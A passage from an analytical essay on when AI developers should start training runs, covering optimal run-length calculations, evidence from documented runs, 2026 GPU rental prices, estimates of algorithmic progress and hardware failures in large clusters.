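They reply that competition has much the same effect as a deadline. Many developers start training runs at different times, and several release models in any given quarter. Of those models, the one trained with the most compute will come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. Developers that train for much longer or much less time will be outclassed, even if nobody has calculated the best length. Sevilla and colleagues add that the calculation is therefore a good upper limit on training time for impressive models,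 assuming that the models with the most compute will also be the most impressive.

The reply successfully defends the upper limit, and it doesn't need the quarterly contest to do so. The race in *Simulations* has no set finishing date either, and a group that starts too long a job can still lose. The developer with the 24-month job could lose this way if it starts today, because a rival with the same budget can wait 8.8 months and finish the same job more than six months earlier.

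The claim that other developers will be outclassed is too strong, however. When several developers release models on the same day after spending the same amount, a run of length L gets a fraction x × e^(1 − x) of the effective compute of the best run, where x is L divided by the best length. At the 2025 rates, this gives:

| Length of run (months) | Effective compute, compared with the best run |
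|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 8.6 | 100% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 18 | 70% |
| 24 | 46% |

Training runs of 6 to 12 months give nearly the same result. By Amodei's figures, the missing 6% would make a difference of about half a percentage point, which customers would hardly notice. Competition would put a developer with a two-year run at a severe disadvantage, but it would do little to push developers from six months towards nine.

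The comparison also depends on equal budgets. A developer that trains for only three months can make up the difference by spending 1.5 times as much as its rivals, and it could well have the strongest model of the quarter despite its poor timing. So a developer may have the most compute because it spent more, not because its run was closest to the best length.

An older project can also respond when a newer one threatens to overtake it. A commenter on the article by Sevilla and colleagues suggested naming their result after Craig Venter, the biologist who started a company in 1998 to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project had been running since 1990, and Venter planned to finish first by using newer techniques. The public project sped up in response, and the two completed their first drafts at about the same time.

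## How developers have actually timed their training runs

The limits on run length are calculated from growth rates, so they describe what developers should do rather than what they have done. The main attempt to compare the two was in 2023. Its author, who was in a mentorship programme that Epoch AI researchers ran that spring with students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, spent about 50 hours checking the calculation against records of past training runs.

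### The 2023 test

The analysis merges several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 training runs. Only 95 had enough information for most of the comparisons, mainly because the records did not show how long the others took. The analysis also adds chip prices and recalculates the compute in each run from its length and the chips' top speed, assuming that developers achieved 30% of that speed.

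The longest run took place in 2019 and lasted 4,320 hours, or about six months. The version of the calculation the author tested gave limits of 42.6, 10, 9.1 and 5.4 months, depending on which improvements it included. The run exceeded only the 5.4-month limit, which combines better hardware, better algorithms and growing budgets. That limit assumes faster algorithmic progress than Sevilla and colleagues use in their own article, where the same case now gives 6.5 months, so it is doubtful that the run counts against the calculation. The other limits were easy to satisfy, and, as the author points out, many different theories would fit the fact that no run lasted longer than six months.

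The calculation was much worse at describing how developers choose when to train. The average run used a chip design that was 2.54 years old, and such chips delivered about half as much calculation per dollar as the best available. Developers would have used recent chips if they had timed their runs to get the most compute for their money. Larger projects also used old designs, with an average age of 2.53 years for runs of more than 100 hours and three years for runs that used more than 10²⁰ FLOP.

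The calculation also implies that if two runs end on the same day, the longer one should use worse hardware. The author looked for this pattern within each year and found it only in 2016, which had just four runs.

The second result is weaker evidence than the first. If a six-month run and a one-month run end on the same day, the longer one started five months earlier, and at the 2022 rate of improvement its chips should be only about 11% worse. A difference that small would be hard to detect among 95 runs on chips of very different ages. New chips also come out only every year or two, as the author notes, so both developers would often have had the same chips to choose from.

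The age of the chips is harder to explain away, though developers may have lost less than half. The study used a single price for each chip design, so a developer that paid less than that for an old design got more for its money than the study calculated. A developer that already owned the chips did not have to decide when to buy them.

The author also found that longer runs got far more compute per dollar of hardware, and concluded that most developers could have gained by training for longer. This result follows almost automatically from the method, which counts the full price of a chip against a run whether the run lasts a day or six months. The result does confirm that most runs ended long before the limit.

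The author emailed many AI researchers to ask what developers had in mind when they timed their training runs. Many did not reply, and many of those who did could not discuss the subject. The most useful answers came from members of EleutherAI, a group that trains and publishes open language models. They said that they and other researchers did not plan around progress in hardware or software because it was too hard to predict. New chips bring large jumps in performance at irregular intervals, and a new training method can appear during a run. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through. That claim is second-hand, and a few members of one open research group do not represent the companies that train the largest models.

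The author was more than 95% confident that the calculation did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their training runs, and 85% confident that it would not in future. The author still found the calculation's upper limits on run length plausible, and suggested a simpler limit of about six months for runs before 2030, based on the longest run in the data.

This verdict seems right about developers' behaviour, but it does not settle Sevilla and colleagues' argument from competition, which requires only that badly timed runs lose, whatever their developers were thinking. Testing that argument would require comparing the runs behind the strongest models in each quarter with those of their rivals, which the study did not do.

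### What developers weigh instead

Jaime Sevilla, the original article's lead author, later replied to the study that he still found the argument coherent and the upper limit of about a year convincing. But he thought developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later.

A developer that reasons this way will usually stop well before the limit, because each month of training improves the model less than the one before. Extending a run from three months to four adds a third to its compute, while extending it from eight to nine adds only an eighth. By Amodei's illustrative figures, the first extension would improve performance on coding tasks by 2.5 percentage points and the second by one. Each extension also costs the developer a month of sales, worth about the same in either case, though the later month may be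 worth more in a fast-growing market.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. New methods had made post-training, the stage that follows the main training run, far more productive. In the article's illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training with the new methods can cut the main run from $200 million to $20 million and get the same overall performance.

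OpenAI could have applied these methods to a larger model, but it released the smaller one in August 2025. Epoch AI argues that a larger model would have required more experiments, data and time, while Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. This explanation is Epoch AI's rather than OpenAI's, and Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run. If the explanation is correct, OpenAI passed up a model trained with more compute because it would have come too late.

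Developers do wait for some things. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that a developer should be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a large run. This fits the calculation's assumption that a developer largely settles its methods at the start. But Douglas meant waiting for a company's own experiments to finish, which it can schedule, rather than for the whole field to improve.

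Companies also know roughly when their own new hardware will arrive. In Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, one speaker recalls that the project began about two years earlier, when the team knew that a big new cluster was coming. The notes are a poor substitute for the recording, but such planning makes sense, because a company that has ordered a cluster can plan around its delivery date without forecasting chip prices in general.

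### Longer runs on ageing chips

The 2023 study found no relationship between the year of a run and its length, but training runs for the largest language models have become longer. Epoch AI took the models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute at release, and had usable estimates of training time for 38 of them. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.3 to 1.5.

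Leading developers' training runs were at first far shorter than the calculated limit and have since lengthened towards it. If developers had been timing their runs by the calculation, run length would have stayed roughly constant for as long as the growth rates did. Engineers may have become better at keeping large clusters running, or the extra compute may have become more valuable compared with an earlier release, but the trend alone isn't enough to tell which.

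The trend also conflicts with the author's 2023 forecast, which extrapolated from the longest run in each year to a maximum of about 6.6 months in 2030. Epoch AI's trend implies that the largest runs will take around seven months by the end of 2026 and reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, though the confidence interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Sevilla's reply gave a slower estimate of about 30% growth a year over the past decade, based on a wider set of notable models. At that rate, large runs would grow from the 90 days that runs such as Llama 3 had taken to nine months around 2030. Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to leading language models because it leaves out small projects, but it covers only models whose training time somebody could estimate.

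Chips stay in use much longer than any training run lasts. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last leading model (one of the ten largest by training compute) trained on it. For Nvidia's V100 and the designs that followed it, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Older designs had a median of 2.6 years. The 3.9-year median comes from only five designs, and it slightly overstates how long the chips were in use, because developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

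At the 2022 rate of improvement, a chip design that is 3.9 years old gives about a third as much calculation per dollar as a new one. Developers still train leading models on such chips, which is sensible if they have already paid for them and the chips are worth more than they cost to run. Because chips stay in use this long, a developer rarely buys them for a single run. A two-month run takes about 4% of a 3.9-year working life, and the developer can use the chips for other work or rent them out the rest of the time.

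### Documented runs from 2025 and 2026

Few developers now publish how long they train. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open models or groups of models, using sources available up to August 2026. Only two met its criterion for disclosing the duration of development. Some of the others gave partial information, such as total chip-hours, but a reader would also need to know how many chips were running to work out the length. The audit did not cover closed models.

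The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has published one of the most detailed accounts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the institute's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The main training took about 47 of those days and post-training took the other nine. The team trained on 512 Nvidia H100 chips for the first nine and a half days, then on 1,024 for another 35 days. The last two and a half days of the main training went to shorter stages with specialised data and longer documents.

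So a developer can double its cluster partway through a run, as Emberson and Edelman assumed when they left rising budgets out of their estimate. But the added chips had the same design as the original ones, so the example does not show how well a run would continue on a new generation of chips. The H100 was about three years old by then, which fits the earlier finding about ageing chips.

The American company Arcee considered chip generations when it trained Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, on 17 trillion tokens of text. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) write in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that limited time and compute made stable training a design priority. The main training run took 33 days on Nvidia's new B300 chips, which were roughly twice as fast as the previous generation. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that training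 would probably have taken two to three months on the older chips, and that by then "we're in a completely new generation of models".

Atkins describes a problem closer to the astronomers' than to the one Sevilla and colleagues considered. Arcee had a more or less fixed job and wanted to finish it before other models made its own obsolete. It used the faster chips to shorten the run rather than to fit more computation into the same time. It is unclear from his remark whether Arcee delayed its start to get those chips.

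*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller project with an even shorter run. The main training stage took about 23 days on up to 512 chips, and the whole project used about 250,000 chip-hours, at an estimated cost of €500,000.

The table compares these runs with Llama 3 and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Amodei gave an approximate training time. The last column applies the formula from the previous section, using the 2025 growth rates and a best length of 8.6 months.

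| Model | Length of main training | Effective compute, compared with the best run |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 23 days | 22% |
| Trinity Large | 33 days | 30% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 47 days | 41% |
| Llama 3 | up to 90 days | up to 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 4 months | 79% |

On paper, the Olmo team could have had nearly two and a half times as much effective compute, for the same money and by the same date, if it had started seven months earlier on a smaller cluster. That holds only if the team bought the chips for this run and had no use for them before or after. If it had other work for them, it gave up much less, and perhaps nothing. The low percentages are therefore better evidence that developers don't buy chips for a single run than that they timed their runs badly.

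None of the three documented runs from 2025 and 2026 comes from a leading closed developer, so they are not evidence for or against the seven-month runs that Epoch AI's trend implies.

### BloombergGPT

In March 2023, the financial information company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model it had trained for finance. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 with specialised models, including BloombergGPT, on eight sets of financial test questions. They found that the general-purpose models could outperform BloombergGPT, but also reported limitations.

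GPT-4 overtook Bloomberg's model, but this does not show that Bloomberg started too early, because OpenAI had a much larger budget and was not running a similar project that had waited for better chips. At the 2025 growth rates, a year's delay would have made Bloomberg's money go about four times as far, which would probably still have left it well behind OpenAI. Bloomberg might have done better to adapt a general model when one became available than to train its own.

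Public test questions also do not measure everything that Bloomberg might have wanted from its own model, such as control over confidential data. An overtaken project attracts more comment than one that did its job for three years, so learning how often specialised projects start too early would require a list of them drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

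## How fast compute and algorithms improve

The estimate that waiting a year would have made Bloomberg's money go about four times as far depends on two rates from 2025, a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in hardware and a threefold yearly improvement in methods. Both rates are uncertain. Rents for Nvidia's chips rose for most of 2026, so a developer that put off renting usually paid more for the same computation. Estimates for methods range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

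### Performance per dollar

The more recent hardware figure of 49% a year comes from sales data. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold, covering 24 designs, and divided it by what buyers spent. Designs that sell more therefore affect the average more. Epoch AI measures performance as the top speed on a chip's specification sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip processes. Otherwise a chip would look twice as good just because it ran twice as fast on numbers half as long.

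In 2025 dollars, a dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Comparing only those two quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The 90% confidence interval for yearly growth is wide, from 36% to 66%, and the twelve quarters of data include only one big change of chip generation. A longer comparison suggests a rate above 40%. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast, so performance per dollar grew by close to 49% a year. The 2022 rate was lower, at 32% a year.

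If methods improve threefold a year, the best length for a training run is 8.5 months when hardware improves by 36% a year, and 7.5 months when it improves by 66%.

An individual buyer's gain from waiting can be very different from the average. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a buyer who wanted only H100s got about 8% more performance per dollar each year. Nearly all the gain came from switching to a newer design. By the end of 2025, GB300s provided 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as H100s.

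Google's TPU v6e looks better still, at nearly six times the H100. But Google did not sell that chip to outsiders, so the figure is based on what Google paid its manufacturing partners, and customers who rent the chip also pay Google's margin. A group whose budget stays the same in dollars, not adjusted for inflation, should use 45% a year instead of 49%.

### Why rents can rise while chips improve

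Epoch AI uses purchase prices and, for every chip design except the H100, applies a single price to the whole period. Its figures therefore don't reflect discounts or temporary shortages. The data stop at the end of 2025.

Rent is the hourly price of using a chip that somebody has already installed, powered and connected. It depends on how many such chips are free and how many customers want them. A better chip normally lowers the rent of older ones, because customers can do the same work for less on the new one. But when the new chip is sold out, customers compete for the older ones and rents go up, even though the best chip on sale is better value than ever.

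정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, according to the compute trading platform Ornn. A chip rented out all year at that rate would bring in about $28,700, more than its 2025 purchase price. The owner also has to pay for the server, electricity and building, and no chip is busy all the time. Even so, the usual rule that a four-year-old design should be cheap clearly no longer held.

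Rents are harder to track than purchase prices because there are several markets. Providers of on-demand chips tend to leave their posted prices unchanged for long periods, then change them abruptly when too many or too few chips are in use, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI developers find chips to rent. Most of the business is in longer contracts, which are negotiated privately. To track those, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants every month. Its broader index adds survey answers to posted prices only for the H100, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, so an index for any other chip may react late when contract prices change.

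### Rents in 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A developer that waited those five months to sign got 28% fewer chip-hours for the same money. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall a long way as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and GB300, came into use.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and for generated images and video, and to a memory shortage. Contract prices for some memory chips were on track to reach four or five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers then raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud providers delayed or dropped planned clusters, which further reduced the supply of chips to rent. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

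Some customers paid extra for long contracts because they worried about future shortages. SiliconANGLE (2026), using prices from the data company Silicon Data, reported in April that long-term contracts were not necessarily cheaper than on-demand rental.

Ornn's rental price for a B200 reached $6.11 an hour on 30 May and then dropped. In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi thought it would struggle to pass that peak, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), but by 7 September it was $6.75. The H100's price was $3.28 that day, up 22% from a month earlier, and 정 explains that companies unable to get enough of the newest chips were turning to older ones.

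The market weakened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to a Chinese newswire's account of that report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. A new US export control order had contributed by keeping chips in the American market that would otherwise have gone abroad. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers had also reduced demand from AI companies. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some of these companies had rented too much.

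Other figures from the same weeks show a smaller fall. Ornn's on-demand price for a B200 dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. The head of Featherless AI, a company that runs open models for customers, said he had leased Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20% below October's average. SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. But Elon Musk said prices for the large clusters that developers use for big training runs were still rising, so a developer planning such a run may not have benefited from the fall.

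Rents also fell from a high level. The B200's spot rent in November was 28% above May's, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents were up 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts.

It is hard to tell whether the fall will continue. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, expects borrowing costs and local opposition to data centers to make AI more expensive to provide. He also reports that cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic have cut what customers pay. Customers' spending is growing much more slowly than their use of AI, which will eventually limit what AI companies can pay in rent.

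### If compute gets dearer

The timing formula can handle a rising price. Suppose compute becomes 35% dearer every year while methods continue to improve threefold. Money then buys less hardware the later a developer spends it, so hardware contributes −0.30 to the growth rate instead of +0.30. The best length for a training run becomes

1/(1.10 − 0.30) = 1.25 years, or 15 months

in place of 8.6. The developer still has a reason to wait, because methods improve faster than compute gets dearer, but the reason is weaker. Take the job from earlier that would need 24 months if it started today. With compute getting cheaper, the best plan was to wait 8.8 months and finish in month 17. With compute getting dearer, the best plan is to wait 7 months and finish in month 22, which saves less than two months. If methods improved by less than 35% a year, the developer should start at once.

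A 35% yearly rise in compute prices is plausible. Silicon Data's figures for the B200 from May to November are equivalent to a rise of 30% a year for 24-month contracts and 49% for 12-month ones. The H100's price rose much faster over the preceding winter, at a rate that would more than double it in a year. That rate is a poor basis for a forecast of several years, but a forecast of steadily cheaper compute would have badly misled a developer deciding in October 2025 whether to wait until March. Better methods could have offset the price rise. If they improved threefold a year, they would have improved 1.58-fold in those five months, and the developer's money would have bought 14% more effective compute in March than in October.

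The formula was designed for a developer that buys its chips. It also fits a developer that rents chips on a fixed monthly budget, if the rental price for the whole run is agreed on the day the run starts.

In either case, the choice between starting and waiting depends on how prices will change, and a high price today is not in itself a reason for either. A developer in September 2026 had a reason to sign a contract quickly if it thought rents would keep rising, and a reason to hold off if it expected the shortage to end. Holding off for two months could have let it buy much more compute, because a rent 30% to 40% lower buys 1.4 to 1.7 times as many chip-hours. Hardware progress at 49% a year would take 11 to 15 months to bring the same gain.

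### Estimating progress in methods

Chips have prices and specification sheets, but training methods have no such record, so researchers have to compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same result. Hernandez and Brown could do this directly for image recognition, using a fixed accuracy standard from 2012. Language models are harder to compare because developers introduced new methods and bigger budgets at the same time. When a 2023 model beats a 2017 model, researchers can't easily tell how much of the improvement comes from each.

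In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical trend to hundreds of past language models and estimated that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They put the yearly rate at about 2.8-fold. Whitfill later argued that the estimate attributes to better methods some of the gains that came from extra compute, and that correcting for this might reduce the 22,000-fold gain to around 2,000-fold.

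*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments that a team from MIT and Olin College ran to find out where the gains had come from. The team started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the modern components had each saved less than half the compute. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including those from the change to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain from making all the changes was 7.9-fold.

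That leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained. The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language model before transformers appeared in 2017, at several sizes. The advantage of transformers grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the size of training runs in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in the team's calculation, gives a 352-fold advantage.

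Replacing Kaplan's recipe with Hoffmann's also saves more in larger runs. The older recipe put too much compute into making models bigger and too little into giving them more data, which wasted more compute as runs grew. The team estimates the saving at 3.7-fold for 2023. The smaller changes together contribute another 2.6-fold. All the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

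About a 6.5-fold difference remains between this figure and the 22,000. Better data, which the team did not test, could explain some of it. The 352 is also uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and extending the measured trend to models thousands of times bigger turns a small error into a large one. The finding that transformers gain more at larger scale is better supported than the exact number.

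The team estimates that methods for small projects, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, or 35% a year. With hardware improving 49% a year, the best length for a run at that scale is about 17 months, compared with 8 months for a developer whose methods improve threefold a year.

Past rates of improvement can also mislead a group deciding whether to wait, because they depend on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers train larger and larger mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, and suppose this design halves the compute a transformer needs at any scale. The methods behind these models would seem to improve by 63% every year compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as the models grow. But they would not improve on ordinary transformers beyond the initial twofold gain. The group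 already has transformers, so only improvement over current methods should matter to it, not the part of the historical rate that comes from LSTMs falling further behind.

This makes the historical rate less reliable, but not necessarily too high. The experiments covered methods up to 2023, so they missed reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although these models cost more to run.

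### An estimate from linked benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, measures progress through models' test scores. Individual tests are little use for long comparisons, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The researchers therefore linked 38 tests through the models that had taken several of them, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

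score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise on that test, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this to all the scores at once puts every model on a single scale, on which GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

To separate methods from compute, the researchers assumed that

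C = k × ln F + b

where F is the compute used in training, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability the same while b rises by that much, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, so the compute needed falls by a factor of

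e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

every year. For a group with a fixed amount of compute, a year's wait would thus add about 0.3 to its model's capability, a little more than a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. The first two Llama families give about fivefold and fourfold a year. Llama 3.1 has a lower k because its larger versions gained less from their extra compute. That leaves more of the general improvement to be explained by better methods, which raises the estimate to about twentyfold. The researchers are suspicious of that result but found no good reason to exclude it. Allowing for statistical error as well, they give a range from 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress. They also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the MIT experiments contradict.

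The table shows the best length for a training run under each of the main estimates, first with hardware improving at 49% a year and then with compute becoming 35% more expensive.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement in methods | Best length, cheaper compute (months) | Best length, dearer compute (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 12.8 | 50 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 10.5 | 27 |
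| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 8.3 | 16 |
| Emberson and Edelman, 2025 | 3-fold | 8.0 | 15 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 5.5 | 8 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 4.4 | 6 |

Anson Ho worked on three of the six estimates, and several draw on Epoch AI's data, so the estimates are less independent than they look. Recent estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because progress has sped up or because researchers now count improvements, such as reasoning, that earlier work left out. Threefold is still a reasonable planning figure because it lies between the reconstruction from experiments and the estimate from test scores. But a developer should check that its plan would also work at twofold and at sixfold. If compute is getting more expensive, the best length ranges from about 30 months at twofold to 8 months at sixfold, so no single starting date suits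 both.

### Does the progress arrive without one's own effort?

The timing calculation assumes that better methods, like better chips, arrive whether or not a group works on them. This is largely true of published methods. The transformer and Hoffmann's recipe, which together account for most of the gains that the MIT team could reconstruct, were both described in public papers. A group that did nothing from 2016 to 2022 could have used both as soon as it resumed work.

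However, the team could examine only methods it knew about, so it could not measure how much progress developers kept secret. If half of the yearly growth in efficiency stays secret, the methods available to an outsider improve 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and the best run length for an outsider is nearly 13 months instead of 8. If all of the growth stayed secret, outsiders would have only better hardware to wait for, and the best length would be 30 months.

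A fixed delay in publication leaves outsiders behind the leading developer but does not change the length of their best run. If every method becomes public exactly a year after the leader starts using it, an outsider is always a year behind, but its methods improve just as fast as the leader's. It will build a weaker model than the leader, and waiting will not close the gap. If the delay instead grows by three months each year, the outsider receives nine months' worth of progress in every twelve, and its best run lengthens to just under 10 months. Outsiders can sometimes shorten the delay by training on the outputs of a leader's model.

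Even a public method may be of limited use to a group that has been waiting, because small trials can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that a change that helps at scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. Kaplan's recipe was wrong partly because the experiments behind it used models that were too small. A developer that constantly runs large projects can more easily notice such mistakes, and it learns which of the hundreds of published ideas are worth using.

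All this assumes that other groups keep working. If every group waited, nobody would run the large experiments that reveal new methods, and progress would slow. Gains from existing methods might slow too. The compute used for notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, and the MIT results suggest that much of the apparent progress in methods came from using them in larger and larger runs. That part of the progress would stop if runs stopped growing.

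As with orders for chips, only the largest developers need to consider their own effect on progress in methods. As a simple illustration, suppose that this progress is proportional to the share of developers still training. If half of them wait, the growth rate for methods falls from 1.10 to 0.55, and the best length for a run rises from 8 months to nearly 13. Some of those waiting would then do better to start. So developers are unlikely to all keep waiting, because each gains less from waiting as more of them do it.

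When many developers postpone their projects, chips sit unused and the cost of renting them falls, which makes it cheaper to start now. In early 2026, developers and cloud providers instead rushed to secure chips before prices rose further, which pushed prices up.

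## Renting, buying and building hardware

The 8.6-month limit applies to a developer that buys chips for a single training run. Many developers rent chips instead, and the largest ones order chips and buildings years before they need them. The best time to start depends on how a developer gets its hardware.

### Why a renter should wait until the last moment

A buyer that starts late has less time to use its chips, but a renter pays by the chip-hour, so it can make up for lost time by renting more chips for the same money. At the March 2026 rate of $2.35 an hour for an H100, $1 million buys about 425,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 590 chips for 30 days or about 17,700 for a single day.

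A buyer's computation is proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S), where T − S is the time left before the deadline. A renter's computation is proportional to e^(gS) alone, which keeps growing until the deadline. Sevilla and colleagues therefore expect renters to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many more chips. They apply this only to runs that need a small fraction of the capacity available for rent.

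If hardware and methods improve at their 2025 rates, a renter that trains on the last day gets 2.7 times as much effective compute as one that trains 8.6 months earlier. Even if rents rise by 35% a year, the later renter gets about 1.8 times as much.

A renter that wants to finish a fixed job as soon as possible should start at once if it can afford the job. If the job costs twice the renter's budget, the renter has to wait until the cost halves, which takes about six months at the 2025 rates.

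### Splitting a run across more chips

Leaving the whole training run until the last day would require an enormous cluster. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. Doing the same work in one day would take about 885,000 H100s, even if the larger cluster ran as efficiently as Meta's.

In each step of training, the chips divide a batch of data between them, combine their results and adjust the model's parameters. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so extra chips can't work on later steps in advance.

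Combining the results also takes time, which doesn't shrink as each chip does less of the work. Suppose a step takes ten seconds, nine for calculation and one for combining the results. With 54 times as many chips, the calculation would take a sixth of a second, but the whole step would still take nearly 1.2 seconds. The run would be less than nine times as fast, and the renter would pay for more than six times as many chip-hours. A developer can keep the chips busier by using larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra data barely improves each adjustment to the model.

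Splitting a training run across a few chips works well. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed training steps on typical university hardware and estimated how long full runs would take. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, would take 72 days to train on one Nvidia A100, 36 on two, 18 on four and nine on eight. But all eight chips were in one machine, where connections are usually much faster than between machines.

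A renter can get most of the benefit of a shorter run without making it extremely short. Cutting a run from 8.6 months to two, and starting it later so that it ends on the same date, gives about 2.2 times as much effective compute at the 2025 rates. Cutting a 54-day run to one day in the same way adds only about 22%, which a small loss of efficiency would cancel out.

### Failures in large clusters

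A bigger cluster also breaks down more often. Meta recorded 419 failures during its 54-day run, or about one for every 50,000 hours that a chip was in use. One failure can stop the whole run, so what matters is how often any chip in the cluster fails. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* works this out for several sizes:

| Chips in the cluster | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
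| 1 | 50,000 hours (about 6 years) |
| 16,384 | 3 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |
| 1 million | 3 minutes |

Developers limit the damage by checkpointing, which means saving the state of the run at regular intervals. After a failure, they have to repeat only the work done since the last save. If each save takes time c and the developer saves at intervals of t, the fraction of time lost is

L = c/t + nλt/2

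where n is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate of one chip. The 2 is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c/(nλ)). Saving took about 2.5 seconds in Meta's case, so the best interval was about four minutes and the loss was 2.1%. On 885,000 chips, with a failure every 3.4 minutes, the best interval would be 32 seconds and the loss about 16%.

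Restarting could be a worse problem. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Meta's cluster took five minutes to reload its saved state from storage. If the larger cluster took as long, it would usually fail again before it had restarted.

Developers can avoid this by keeping copies of the saved state in the memory of other chips, as Google DeepMind has done, and by having spare machines ready. If replacing a broken machine took a day, a million-chip cluster would need only about 480 spares, fewer than one for every 200 machines in use. Epoch AI concludes that failures will not limit the size of training runs.

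That conclusion is convincing for a company that runs its own cluster for years, but less so for a group that rents a huge cluster for one day. New hardware tends to fail more often during a break-in period, and Meta's figures come from chips that were past it. The group would also have no time to find and fix the kind of errors that fill Meta's OPT logbook.

### Finding chips to rent

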